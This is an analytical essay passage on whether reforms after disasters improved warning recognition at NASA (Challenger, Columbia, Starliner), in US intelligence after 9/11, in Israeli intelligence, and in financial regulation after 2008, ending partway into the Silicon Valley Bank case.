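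In one respect, NASA did worse before Columbia than before Challenger. Booster engineers had documented their growing worry about the seals before Challenger, but the board that investigated Columbia found no similar record of concern about foam. In press briefings after Columbia was lost, the shuttle program's manager still doubted that foam was the cause.

NASA had improved in some ways. It grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger while engineers redesigned and tested the joint. It later delayed launches, sometimes for months, to fix wiring faults and other problems that could clearly lead to the loss of a shuttle. News of the foam strike spread among engineers much faster than the worries about cold had in 1986, and safety staff were at least present for the discussions.

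But NASA had again put the burden of proof on the people who were worried. Managers were under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and the 87 safe flights since Challenger made them more confident than that record justified. One reform may have made foam easier to ignore. After Challenger, NASA began sorting familiar, "in-family" problems from unfamiliar ones so that the unfamiliar ones would get more attention, and engineers counted foam as familiar because it had come off so often.

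### Separate technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked to the US Navy's submarine programs for a better model. There, a separate technical organization owns the safety requirements, and program managers, who must worry about cost and schedule, cannot waive them on their own. The Navy's reactor program had also taught more than 5,000 people the lessons of Challenger since 1996. NASA did not make comparable use of its own accidents to train new engineers.

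The board therefore wanted an independent technical authority to set NASA's technical requirements and decide on exceptions, with a voice equal to the program managers'. This authority would do more than monitor other people's decisions. The board warned that NASA's staff would resist the changes.

NASA now has three technical authorities: its chief engineer, its chief of safety and mission assurance, and its chief health and medical officer. In SpacePolicyOnline's *Lessons Learned from Challenger and Columbia Guide Starliner Decisions* (2024), the safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said the authorities have staff within project teams but are not under the program manager's control. At the time of the shuttle losses, he said, program managers "had near unilateral decision making." After Columbia, the agency also created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center to give programs an independent technical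 opinion. Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, said the new structure provides a formal process for deciding on dissenting opinions.

### The Starliner flight

DeLoach and Bowersox were speaking during a dispute. In 2014 NASA had hired Boeing and SpaceX to develop separate spacecraft to carry astronauts to the space station. Both contracts had fixed prices, and NASA was buying a transport service rather than vehicles of its own. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, made uncrewed test flights in 2019 and 2022, and thrusters failed on both.

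On June 5, 2024, Starliner took off with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the space station the next day, five thrusters shut down, and the spacecraft could not fully control its movement for a time. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. Engineers then spent weeks trying to determine whether the thrusters would work on the way home. Boeing was confident they would, but NASA's managers could not tell how much use the thrusters would survive.

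On August 24, NASA decided to bring Starliner home empty and return the astronauts on a SpaceX capsule. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024) reported that the decision was unanimous among the organizations polled, which included the three technical authorities and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center. Wayne Hale, a former shuttle program manager, was surprised that nobody disagreed. The administrator, Bill Nelson, cited the two lost shuttles when he explained the decision. NASA Watch (2024), a website that often criticizes the agency, concluded that the safety culture built after Columbia had worked.

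| | Challenger | Columbia | Starliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier warnings | Damaged seals | Repeated foam loss | Thruster failures on two test flights |
| Time to decide | One evening | About two weeks | About 11 weeks |
| Safety staff | Not on the call | Present, but did not object | Took part in the final poll |
| Cautious option | Wait for warmer weather | Photograph the wing, then attempt a repair or rescue | Use another spacecraft |
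| Decision | Launch | Land without inspecting the wing | Return without the crew |

### What the investigators found

The official investigation report, which NASA (2026) released on February 19, was much more critical. Investigators interviewed 66 people about how NASA and Boeing had made decisions. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), which quotes the report at length, shows that the trouble started years before the flight. Tests before 2019 had indicated that the thrusters might exceed their qualified temperature limits, and NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. Jared Isaacman, who became administrator in December 2025, said that inquiries into the earlier flights had often stopped short of the cause or accepted a failure as unexplained. This closely resembles how NASA handled Challenger's seals and Columbia's foam.

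The investigators traced the problem to three root causes. NASA's hands-off contract had left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft, Boeing had done inadequate systems engineering, and the program had accepted more risk because it wanted two successful providers so much. Similarly, under the 1996 shuttle contract, NASA gave up direct oversight and lost some of its ability to judge a contractor's work.

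Schedule pressure had also returned. In the five years before the flight, the Starliner program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Launch dates kept slipping a little at a time, so staff seldom had a long enough break to take on a major repair. According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026), the investigators said that always being close to a launch caused fatigue, lost trust and limited efforts to reduce risk.

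The arguments over how to bring the crew home were bitter. People described yelling in meetings, and one compared opposing the program's position to "pushing a rock uphill." Some felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Roberto (2026), who teaches the Columbia case, quotes an excerpt that says leaders from Boeing and NASA's program repeatedly signaled that they were ready to undock, which many colleagues thought premature.

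Adding more independent voices also caused problems. Staff outside the program felt excluded from important decisions, while those inside felt overwhelmed by outside input. The roles of NASA's program offices and Boeing overlapped, and people were unsure who had the authority to decide. Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case one proved decisive.

### Did the reforms work?

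NASA's decision to return Starliner without its crew in 2024 is good evidence that the agency had become better at acting on a warning. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, NASA managers pressed a worried contractor, whose executives then overruled their own engineers. With Starliner, NASA kept the crew on the station even though the contractor was confident in the spacecraft and the decision brought considerable cost and embarrassment. The people who objected evidently had a miserable time, but their concerns reached NASA's leaders.

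Starliner landed safely in September, but a thruster in the crew capsule failed during the descent. It was not one of the thrusters that had worried NASA. Investigators said one more failure in the same control axis would have killed anyone on board. The safe landing therefore doesn't show that the decision was too cautious.

It is harder to say how much credit the technical authorities deserve. With Starliner, NASA had 11 weeks, a space station where the astronauts could wait, and another company's capsule to bring them home. The warning was also unusually clear, because five thrusters had plainly failed. Columbia's managers had to interpret a blurry film of a foam strike, a familiar event, and they believed nothing could be done about any damage. NASA's program managers in 2003 might have made the same decision about Starliner if the choice had been this easy.

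Before the launch, the same structure, with its technical authorities already in place, had not stopped NASA from putting two people on a spacecraft with a known, unresolved thruster problem. Having technical authorities therefore did not guarantee that NASA would avoid normalization of deviance. NASA seems to have become better at responding to an obvious danger, but there is less sign that it has become better at recognizing one it has grown used to.

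The investigation's account of the organization depends heavily on what people remembered after an angry dispute, and NASA removed many technical details from the public version. Isaacman is also not a neutral commentator, since he was criticizing his predecessor's decisions and had twice flown on the SpaceX capsule that competes with Starliner. But NASA says the investigators finished in November 2025, before he took office, and they faulted NASA as well as Boeing.

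NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also covers both shuttle losses. Isaacman cautioned against taking the classification as a comparison with those losses. In SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), he explained that it reflected the cost, about $200 million against a threshold of $2 million, and what might have happened if Starliner had been unable to dock. NASA had recently given the same classification to a research plane's wheels-up landing, which injured nobody.

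NASA did not classify the Starliner crew flight as a mishap until 20 months after the docking. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said that an earlier declaration would have made it much clearer who was responsible for deciding how to bring the crew home. The investigators wanted the classification partly so that later engineers could find the flight in NASA's mishap database. Still, NASA had commissioned a thorough investigation of a flight on which nobody died. Klotz observes in *NASA Leadership Lapse Compromised Safety In Starliner Crew Flight Test* that criticism this severe has historically followed a fatal accident.

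## Did intelligence reforms after 9/11 improve warning?

The reforms after September 11 were much larger than NASA's, and the agencies involved had to detect people who were trying to hide. Between 2002 and 2005, the US government created a new department, a new post to head intelligence and a new counterterrorism center, and the FBI changed its priorities. Later cases suggest that agencies became better at collecting and sharing warnings, but that officials still often failed to recognize which ones mattered.

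### What changed

The Department of Homeland Security began work in early 2003. It absorbed 22 agencies, including those responsible for borders, immigration, airport security and disaster relief. It also had its own intelligence analysts.

In August 2004 President Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center by executive order, and Congress wrote it into law that December. Analysts from different agencies work there to combine everything the government knows about terrorism, apart from purely domestic cases, and to maintain a central database of known and suspected terrorists.

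The December law, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, also created the post of Director of National Intelligence. The new director would lead all the intelligence agencies, as the CIA director had, but without running any one of them. Supporters hoped this would give him the time and impartiality that CIA directors had lacked.

The FBI's reform changed what people did more than whom they reported to. Its director, Robert Mueller, made preventing attacks the bureau's first priority, ahead of solving crimes. The number of Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which FBI agents work with local police and other agencies, rose from 35 to more than 100. Agents had to follow up every terrorism tip, and they made heavy use of informants to find potential attackers who had not yet done anything.

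### How the Pentagon kept its agencies

The 9/11 Commission wanted the new director to control the agencies' budgets, but most of the money belonged to the Pentagon. *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* (Best and Cumming, 2011) puts the defense secretary's share at an estimated 85 percent. That share funded the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the agencies that operate spy satellites and analyze their pictures.

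Laurie West Van Hook, a historian in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, recounts that the heads of the NSA and the imagery agency saw merit in moving their agencies under the new director. Their boss, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, disagreed, and the White House left the agencies in the Pentagon. The Senate then passed a bill, 96 to 2, that also kept them there but gave the director full authority over the main intelligence budget. House Republicans passed a rival bill that favored the Pentagon.

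Duncan Hunter, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, asked the country's top general, Richard Myers, for his opinion, and published Myers's letter supporting the House version. Many people concluded from it that a stronger director would put American troops at risk. Dick Cheney had made much the same argument in 1992, but now the country was at war.

According to *Legal Echoes* (Warner, 2006), negotiators exchanged more than a dozen offers before they agreed on wording that required the director to use his powers in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" the responsibilities of department heads. The director could "develop and determine" the intelligence budget and direct when the money was released, but Congress would still give the money to the departments, and their staff would spend it. Hunter called the negotiations "a holding action," and the Senate Intelligence Committee's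 chairman, Pat Roberts, said the director had gained "marginally improved budget authorities."

The second director of national intelligence, Mike McConnell, reportedly complained in 2007 that he had no direct authority over any agency except the CIA. His successor, Dennis Blair, found that even the CIA could defy him. Blair wanted the final say over who represented US intelligence in foreign capitals, a role that usually went to the CIA's station chiefs. The head of the CIA was close to the president, and Blair lost. He resigned in May 2010. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) argues that after this defeat nobody in Washington saw the director as especially important.

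Weak legal powers are only part of the explanation. Best and Cumming point out that the House Intelligence Committee was disappointed that the director had not coordinated the agencies more aggressively. McConnell conceded that the law had strengthened his position and that intelligence leaders had not issued the guidance needed to define his powers. So the reform's first years don't show whether the stronger director the commission proposed would have done better.

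### Three attackers the government already knew about

On November 5, 2009, Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at the Fort Hood base in Texas. The FBI had intercepted his messages to Anwar al-Awlaki, a preacher in Yemen with ties to al-Qaeda, and in January its San Diego office had sent the first two to a task force in Washington. A commission led by William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA, reported in 2012 that the Washington task force took about 50 days to assign the lead. The officer who received it waited until the 90-day deadline, then spent four hours on it. He read personnel files that praised Hasan's research on Islam and decided not to interview him.

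Hasan kept writing to Awlaki. The San Diego staff read the later messages but did not connect them with the first two. They had thousands of other messages to review, and their computer system did not automatically link messages from the same person.

The Army also had evidence about Hasan. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins reported in *A Ticking Time Bomb* (2011) that his classmates and instructors had heard him defend violent extremism, but his superiors wrote favorable evaluations and promoted him. The task forces existed to bring such evidence together, and the officer who handled the lead in Washington came from the Defense Department. But he did not speak to Hasan's superiors, so nobody saw the messages and the colleagues' complaints together.

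Seven weeks later, on Christmas Day, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. The Heritage Foundation's *30 Terrorist Plots Foiled* recounts that the bomb failed and passengers restrained him. The month before, his father had told US officials in Nigeria that he feared his son had become involved with extremists in Yemen. The NSA had also picked up signs that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing a Nigerian for an attack. The counterterrorism center entered Abdulmutallab in its database, but nobody added him to the lists used to screen passengers. The State Department did not realize he had a US visa, partly because an official had misspelled his name.

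The CIA had made a similar mistake with Khalid al-Mihdhar's visa before September 11, but this time the agencies had shared most of what they knew. President Obama's review, published in January 2010, found that the government had enough information to potentially disrupt the plot but failed to put it together. The Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 failures that May and concluded that the counterterrorism center was not organized adequately for its mission. This case is strong evidence against the reorganization, because Congress had created the center to do this work.

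The evidence of failure is weaker for the Boston Marathon bombing of April 15, 2013, in which Tamerlan Tsarnaev and his brother killed three people and injured more than 260. In March 2011, Russia's security service told the FBI that Tsarnaev was a radical who planned to join underground groups in Russia. An agent interviewed him and his parents, found no link to terrorism and closed the inquiry. The FBI asked Russia for more information and got no answer. In January 2012, Tsarnaev flew to Russia for six months. His trip set off an automatic alert to a customs officer on the Boston task force, but the FBI did not reopen the case.

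Four inspectors general reviewed the Boston case and reported in 2014 that the agencies had generally shared information and followed procedures. They thought the FBI agent could have done more, for example by talking to Tsarnaev's former girlfriend or his mosque, but could not say whether this would have prevented the attack. Russia had withheld a recording in which Tsarnaev discussed jihad with his mother.

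| | Signals | Collection | Recognition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood, 2009 | Messages to Awlaki, colleagues' concerns | Succeeded, but in two separate places | Failed | A four-hour records check |
| Christmas Day, 2009 | Father's warning, intercepts from Yemen | Succeeded | Failed | No watch-listing, visa left valid |
| Boston, 2013 | Russian tip, trip to Russia | Partial, because Russia withheld evidence | Failed | Interviews, then no response to the trip |

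Agencies failed to recognize the threat in all three cases. Hindsight makes these mistakes look easier to avoid than they were, since Tsarnaev's was one of about 1,000 such assessments the Boston task force carried out in 2011. An agency that checks thousands of people and clears nearly all of them will sometimes clear a future attacker. But it's hard to excuse the four-hour check on Hasan this way, because calling his superiors would have taken very little effort.

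### What exposed the plots that failed

Studying only successful attacks makes any agency look incompetent, so Erik Dahl, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, collected data on plots that failed. In an article for START, a research consortium on terrorism, he counted 109 failed plots within the United States since September 11. Traditional police work helped stop more than 75 percent of them, through undercover officers, informants and tips from the public. Most plots took months or years to develop, even when only one or two people were involved, which gave investigators time.

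*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2010) found much the same when it examined 86 foiled and executed plots against US targets from 1999 to 2009. Observations by police or the public led to the discovery of more than 80 percent of the foiled plots, according to The American Prospect's account of the study. Strom and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated the intelligence agencies' role, because they used public sources and studied mostly domestic cases.

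These findings suggest that the lack of a powerful coordinator was not the main problem. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, which compared foiled plots with successful ones, concluded that much of the reform effort was "aimed at fixing the wrong problems." But the FBI's shift to prevention was also a reform, and it put many more agents and informants where they could hear about a plot. The data are therefore stronger evidence against creating the new director's position than against reform in general.

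*39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill, 2011) credited the foiled plots overwhelmingly to the Bush administration's policies on intelligence gathering and information sharing. Other supporters of the administration cited them in defense of the Patriot Act, the war in Afghanistan and detention at Guantánamo Bay, according to the American Security Project's *Ordinary Measures, Extraordinary Results*. A list of foiled plots can't settle which policy deserves the credit. That would require knowing how investigators found each plot and whether they could have found it under the old rules.

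The reformers' best example is probably the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. He emailed an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan to ask about explosives. The NSA was monitoring the contact's address and passed the message to the FBI, which identified Zazi, followed him from Colorado to New York and arrested him within two weeks. In 2000 and 2001, the CIA and the FBI had taken more than a year to share similar information about two hijackers in California. But the new director had no obvious part in Zazi's arrest, which resulted from surveillance powers and closer cooperation between the NSA and the FBI.

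The counts are also a poor measure of how dangerous the plots were. In some cases an FBI informant supplied the fake bomb or much of the plan, and the suspect might never have managed an attack alone. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) notes that organizations that study terrorism prosecutions think the government has exaggerated how many plots it foiled.

### Why was there no second September 11?

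In the 25 years since September 11, no terrorist attack in the United States has come close to its scale. That is weaker evidence for the reforms than it seems, just as 87 safe shuttle flights were weak evidence of NASA's safety. If attacks of that size happened at random about once every 25 years, there would be about a 37 percent chance of going 25 years without one, even with no reforms.

Several other changes made another 9/11 less likely. Airlines strengthened cockpit doors, and passengers learned to fight back, as they did on Christmas Day. The United States destroyed al-Qaeda's bases in Afghanistan and killed or captured many of its planners. Stricter visa checks kept some people out. Intelligence contributed to several of these measures, but none depended on a new Director of National Intelligence. The reforms may well have prevented some attacks, but nobody can estimate how many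 just from the absence of another 9/11.

A lull in one kind of attack can also hide a growing threat of another. In a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, Dahl argues that the Department of Homeland Security was slow to respond as the threat shifted toward domestic terrorism, and that this helped create the conditions for later deadly attacks, including the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021.

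### Money, false leads and privacy

The FBI's promise to follow every tip produced a great many false leads. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2008 that the bureau had recorded about 108,000 potential threats, suspicious incidents and watch-list encounters between July 2004 and November 2007, and that the overwhelming majority had nothing to do with terrorism. The effort still had some value, since it led to more than 600 investigations in a little over a year.

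Some of the new intelligence gathering produced almost nothing useful. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee examined 13 months of reports from fusion centers, the state and local offices that share intelligence with the Department of Homeland Security, and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat. The department could not say how much federal money it had spent on the centers, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

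The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records had similar results and intruded more on privacy. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome. A New York police unit spent years mapping Muslim neighborhoods, businesses and mosques, and a senior officer testified in 2012 that its work had not led to a terrorism investigation in his roughly six years in charge. Such surveillance may also weaken detection. Strom and colleagues warned that profiling by race or religion endangers the trust of people close to radical movements, whose tips are among the best sources of warning.

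After the attempted bombing on Christmas Day 2009, the government made it easier to put people on watch lists. The counterterrorism center's database grew from about 550,000 names then to about 1.1 million by the end of 2013. The change made a warning like the one from Abdulmutallab's father more likely to have an effect, but it also exposed more innocent travelers to searches and missed flights.

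In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart asked whether the whole effort was worth its price. They estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before September 11. The spending pays for itself if the number of attacks that would otherwise succeed each year is at least

*N* = *C* / (*L* × *R*),

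where *C* is the extra cost, *L* is the loss from one attack and *R* is the share of the risk that the extra spending removes. They generously set *R* at 45 percent. For an attack that does $100 million of damage, such as a car bomb in Times Square, *N* is about 1,667 a year, or more than four a day.

One reply is that the answer depends almost entirely on the size of the attack. With a loss of $200 billion, roughly that of September 11, the same formula requires one attack every 14 months to justify the spending. With a nuclear explosion that costs $5 trillion, it requires one every 30 years, a rate some officials would not think absurd. Defenders of the spending add that the formula may understate some costs of a large attack, such as public panic or another war, and that good security is the reason so few attacks occur.

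Mueller and Stewart's strongest answer is that capable terrorists seem to be rare. Most of the plotters in the American cases they studied were incompetent, and many had no realistic chance of building a working bomb. Their calculation is persuasive about spending to prevent ordinary attacks, but less so about very rare catastrophes, whose probability nobody knows. It covers guards, barriers and airport screening as well as intelligence, so it can't show whether the counterterrorism center or the FBI's new task forces were good value.

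### Israel's devil's advocates

Israel has tested a reform aimed directly at recognition for much longer. Before the war of October 1973, its military intelligence had plenty of evidence that Egypt and Syria were preparing for war, but believed that Egypt would not attack until it had better long-range weapons. A commission led by the judge Shimon Agranat investigated the failure and wanted more than one organization to assess the danger of war. The foreign ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, acquired or expanded research units. Military intelligence also created a small review department whose officers act as devil's advocates.

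Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the military's research division, described this unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its experienced officers criticized the division's assessments and wrote papers arguing the opposite case. The papers went to the head of military intelligence and senior decision makers, so the analysts whose views they challenged could not suppress them. Analysts elsewhere in the division could also circulate dissenting opinions.

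On October 7, 2023, fifty years and a day after the 1973 war began, Hamas attacked from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The New York Times reported that November that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year earlier. The roughly 40-page document, which Israeli officials called Jericho Wall, described much of what later happened. Officers thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel responsible for Gaza dismissed her scenario as imaginary.

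The Israeli army published its own investigations of the October 7, 2023 attack in February 2025. They found that intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a major war. The night before the attack, officers saw that dozens of Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which Hamas had done before without attacking. Commanders discussed this and other signs in the early hours, thought an exercise was more likely than an attack, and did not put the border on full alert.

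So the 2023 failure came at the same step as the 1973 failure. Israel also had gaps in collection, since it had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios, but it had Hamas's attack plan. Having several agencies assess the threat did not help much, because the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, also thought that Hamas preferred calm. Separate agencies provide a useful check only if they can reach different conclusions, and Israel's agencies relied on much of the same information and shared an assumption that suited the government's policy.

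The devil's advocate unit may have done its job. Israeli news organizations have reported that its head warned in September 2023 that Hamas might be ready to escalate. If so, the warning reached senior officers but did not persuade them. The role itself is part of the difficulty, because an officer who must always argue against the prevailing view will predict war in quiet years as well as dangerous ones. Commanders therefore learn little from the prediction alone. They have to judge his evidence, and a commander who is already confident may not bother.

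The Israeli reforms may have achieved something in fifty years, since any successes would have attracted less attention than failures. The army was also investigating itself, and in November 2025 a panel of former senior officers led by retired general Sami Turgeman judged some of its inquiries inadequate. But the unit clearly could not protect Israel from the kind of mistake it was created to prevent.

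### Shrinking the director's office

The US government has begun to take apart some of what it built after September 11. Tulsi Gabbard, who became Director of National Intelligence in 2025, announced that August that she would cut the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) by nearly half. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan called the office bloated and politicized and promised savings of more than $700 million a year. Gabbard scaled back separate centers for cyber threats, foreign influence, and weapons proliferation and biosecurity. She also closed the group that produced long-range forecasts.

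ODNI justified several of these cuts by pointing out that the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, already followed the same subjects. But the government soon weakened the council too by cutting its staff. Gabbard left in June 2026, and President Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no experience in national security. According to Curlee and Feinberg, Pulte dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff. In *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*, Lillis, Holmes and colleagues quote an official who called the council "severely understaffed."

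The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reported in July that the director's office had shrunk from about 2,000 people in January 2025 to little more than half that number. Officials said the cuts had not significantly affected the counterterrorism center. Many of the people who left were on loan from other agencies and returned to them, so the government did not lose all of their expertise.

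Members of both parties complained about the office's size. Curlee, who had recently resigned from the CIA, and Feinberg are open critics of the administration and strongly oppose what Gabbard and Pulte did, but even they concede that the office's impact over two decades was "at best, modest." They credit it with common standards for analysis, which made agencies' reports easier to compare, but say the ideas behind those standards date back to a 1949 book.

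They worry more about who controls the office than about its size. In 2025, Gabbard removed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council after he refused to change an assessment that contradicted the administration's claims about a Venezuelan gang. An analyst who expects to lose her job for an unwelcome conclusion may recognize a danger and not report it. Distrust of Pulte also directly affected collection. Curlee and Feinberg report that lawmakers let Section 702 expire because they were unwilling to leave him in charge of it. Section 702 allows the NSA to target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, as it did with Zazi's contact in Pakistan.

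The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May 2026, would abolish various posts and centers in the office and limit the counterterrorism center's activities inside the United States.

Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor, took over as director in August. Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, relays a New York Times report that Clayton wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the 18 agencies. By November he was asking some departed staff to come back, starting with those who had been sent back to their home agencies, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

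## Did financial regulators see trouble sooner after 2008?

After the 2008 crash, Congress gave financial regulators far more data and required large banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Large banks became sturdier, but there is less evidence that regulators became better at noticing danger. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had known about some of its most serious problems for more than a year.

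### What regulators missed

In the years before 2008, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who could repay only if house prices kept rising. Banks bundled these loans into securities and sold them around the world. Some officials noticed the risky lending, and the FBI warned in 2004 that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic. But regulators mostly failed to see how far the losses would spread. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), told Congress that the damage from risky mortgages seemed "likely to be contained."

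The crisis spread partly because investment banks such as Lehman Brothers relied on loans that came due within days. Many of these were repo loans, in which the borrower sells a security and promises to buy it back soon at a slightly higher price. When lenders began to doubt the mortgage securities, they stopped renewing the loans, which had the same effect as a bank run. The insurer AIG had also sold private contracts, called credit default swaps, that promised to cover other companies' losses on mortgage securities, and it could not pay. No regulator could see who owed what to whom. Each agency watched its own kind of company, and none was responsible for the system as a whole.

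### New ways to watch the system

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main financial regulators under the Treasury secretary. Its members keep their own powers, so it has some of the weakness of the Director of National Intelligence. The Council can place a large company that isn't a bank under the Fed's supervision if the company's failure could endanger the financial system. It did this to three insurers and a finance company. One of the insurers, MetLife, won a court case against the Council in 2016, and by late 2018 the Council had released the other three companies.

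The act also created the Office of Financial Research to collect data and study risks for the Council. According to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research*, fees on large financial companies pay for it. The act required traders to report swaps to central databases. People who reported fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, could receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties if the total exceeded $1 million.

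The best-known new tool was the annual stress test, which the Fed had improvised during the crisis in 2009. The Fed invents a severe recession, such as the 2022 scenario in which unemployment rose to 10 percent and commercial property lost nearly 40 percent of its value. Banks send the Fed details of their loans and investments, and the Fed's models estimate each bank's losses and income in that scenario over the next nine quarters.

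Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-adjusted assets, so its capital ratio is 12 percent. In the hypothetical recession it loses $8 billion and earns $4 billion, leaving it with $8 billion of capital. If its risk-adjusted assets stay the same, its ratio falls by 4 percentage points. The Fed adds those 4 points and an allowance for a year of planned dividends to the basic minimum of 4.5 percent. If the dividends equal half a percentage point, the bank must normally keep its ratio at 9 percent or more.

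The Fed's stress test makes a bank hold enough capital to survive the recession in the scenario. It can also reveal an unnoticed danger, but only if the scenario includes it. Interest rates usually fall in a recession, so short-term rates stayed near zero in the 2022 scenario. The Fed actually raised them that year from near zero to more than 4 percent.

### March 2020 and Archegos

It is fairly clear that banks became more resilient after 2008, but this doesn't show that regulators detected trouble sooner. A bank with plenty of capital can survive a danger that its regulator never saw, and a bank failure doesn't prove that the regulator missed the danger. The average capital ratio of the largest US banks rose from about 5.5 percent in early 2009 to more than 12 percent by 2017, and these banks kept lending when the pandemic began in 2020. The government and the Fed also provided trillions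 of dollars of support that spring, so nobody knows how the banks would have managed alone.

In the same month, March 2020, it became clear that regulators had missed trouble in the market for US government bonds. Investors sold the bonds so quickly that dealers struggled to handle the trades, although these bonds are normally among the easiest assets in the world to sell. Some of the large sellers were hedge funds that had borrowed heavily through repo to profit from tiny price differences between bonds and bond futures. The Fed bought more than $1 trillion of the bonds by mid-April to steady the market.

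Although regulators could not have predicted the pandemic, they could have known more about the borrowing. In 2015, the Office of Financial Research helped run a small trial to collect data on repo loans arranged privately between two parties, a kind that hedge funds use heavily. It began collecting the data permanently only in December 2024, 14 years after the law and nearly five years after the breakdown. The office's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for 2027 estimates that the permanent collection made more than $5 trillion of repo visible to regulators for the first time, on top of $7 trillion they could already see.

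Archegos was a private firm that managed the fortune of one investor, Bill Hwang. It used swaps with several banks to make enormous bets on a few stocks without owning the shares. Each bank could see its own contracts with Archegos but not Archegos's contracts with the other banks. When the stocks fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay, and the banks lost more than $10 billion between them.

Dodd-Frank had required traders to report this type of swap, but the SEC's reporting rules did not take effect until November 2021, eight months after Archegos collapsed. Firms that managed a single family's money were also exempt from registering as investment advisers. The regulators therefore had little chance to recognize the danger. Credit Suisse, which lost about $5.5 billion, had much more information. Lawyers the bank hired to investigate found that its staff had repeatedly seen Archegos exceed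 risk limits, but that managers had not made it reduce its bets.

### Madoff and the people who find fraud

The SEC had the information it needed to catch Bernard Madoff, who ran probably the largest Ponzi scheme in history, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992. In one, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos showed that Madoff's supposed strategy would have required more stock options than existed. SEC staff examined or investigated Madoff five times but never checked with an outside party that his trades were real. Two SEC offices once examined him at the same time and didn't know it until he told them. In 2006 he gave investigators his account number at the clearinghouse that would have held his shares, but they did not follow up. He confessed in December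 2008, when he could no longer pay investors who wanted their money back.

The SEC then created a central database for tips, set up specialist investigation units and required surprise audits of many advisers who hold their clients' assets. These changes and the new rewards greatly increased the amount of information it collected. The SEC received about 3,000 whistleblower tips in the 2012 fiscal year and nearly 25,000 in 2024, although two people sent more than 14,000 of those in 2024. It now has fewer people to read them. Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC* reports that the agency had more than 5,000 employees in 2024 and requested 4,177 for 2027.

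Research on who uncovers fraud supports rewarding insiders who report it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, the media 13 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In health care, where employees can earn a share of the money the government recovers, they revealed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

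This comparison does not prove that money made the difference, because health care differs from other industries in many ways. The study also covers only discovered frauds, and the same economists later estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected. Rewards would not have fixed the SEC's failure to catch Madoff, because Markopolos gave the agency his analysis without being promised any money. The specialist units and the tip database address that failure more directly, but we can't tell from the number of tips whether they work.

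### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of technology startups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise. A $100 ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth only about $80 when new bonds pay 4 percent. By the end of 2022 the bank's unrealized losses on the bonds it planned to keep until they matured were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital.

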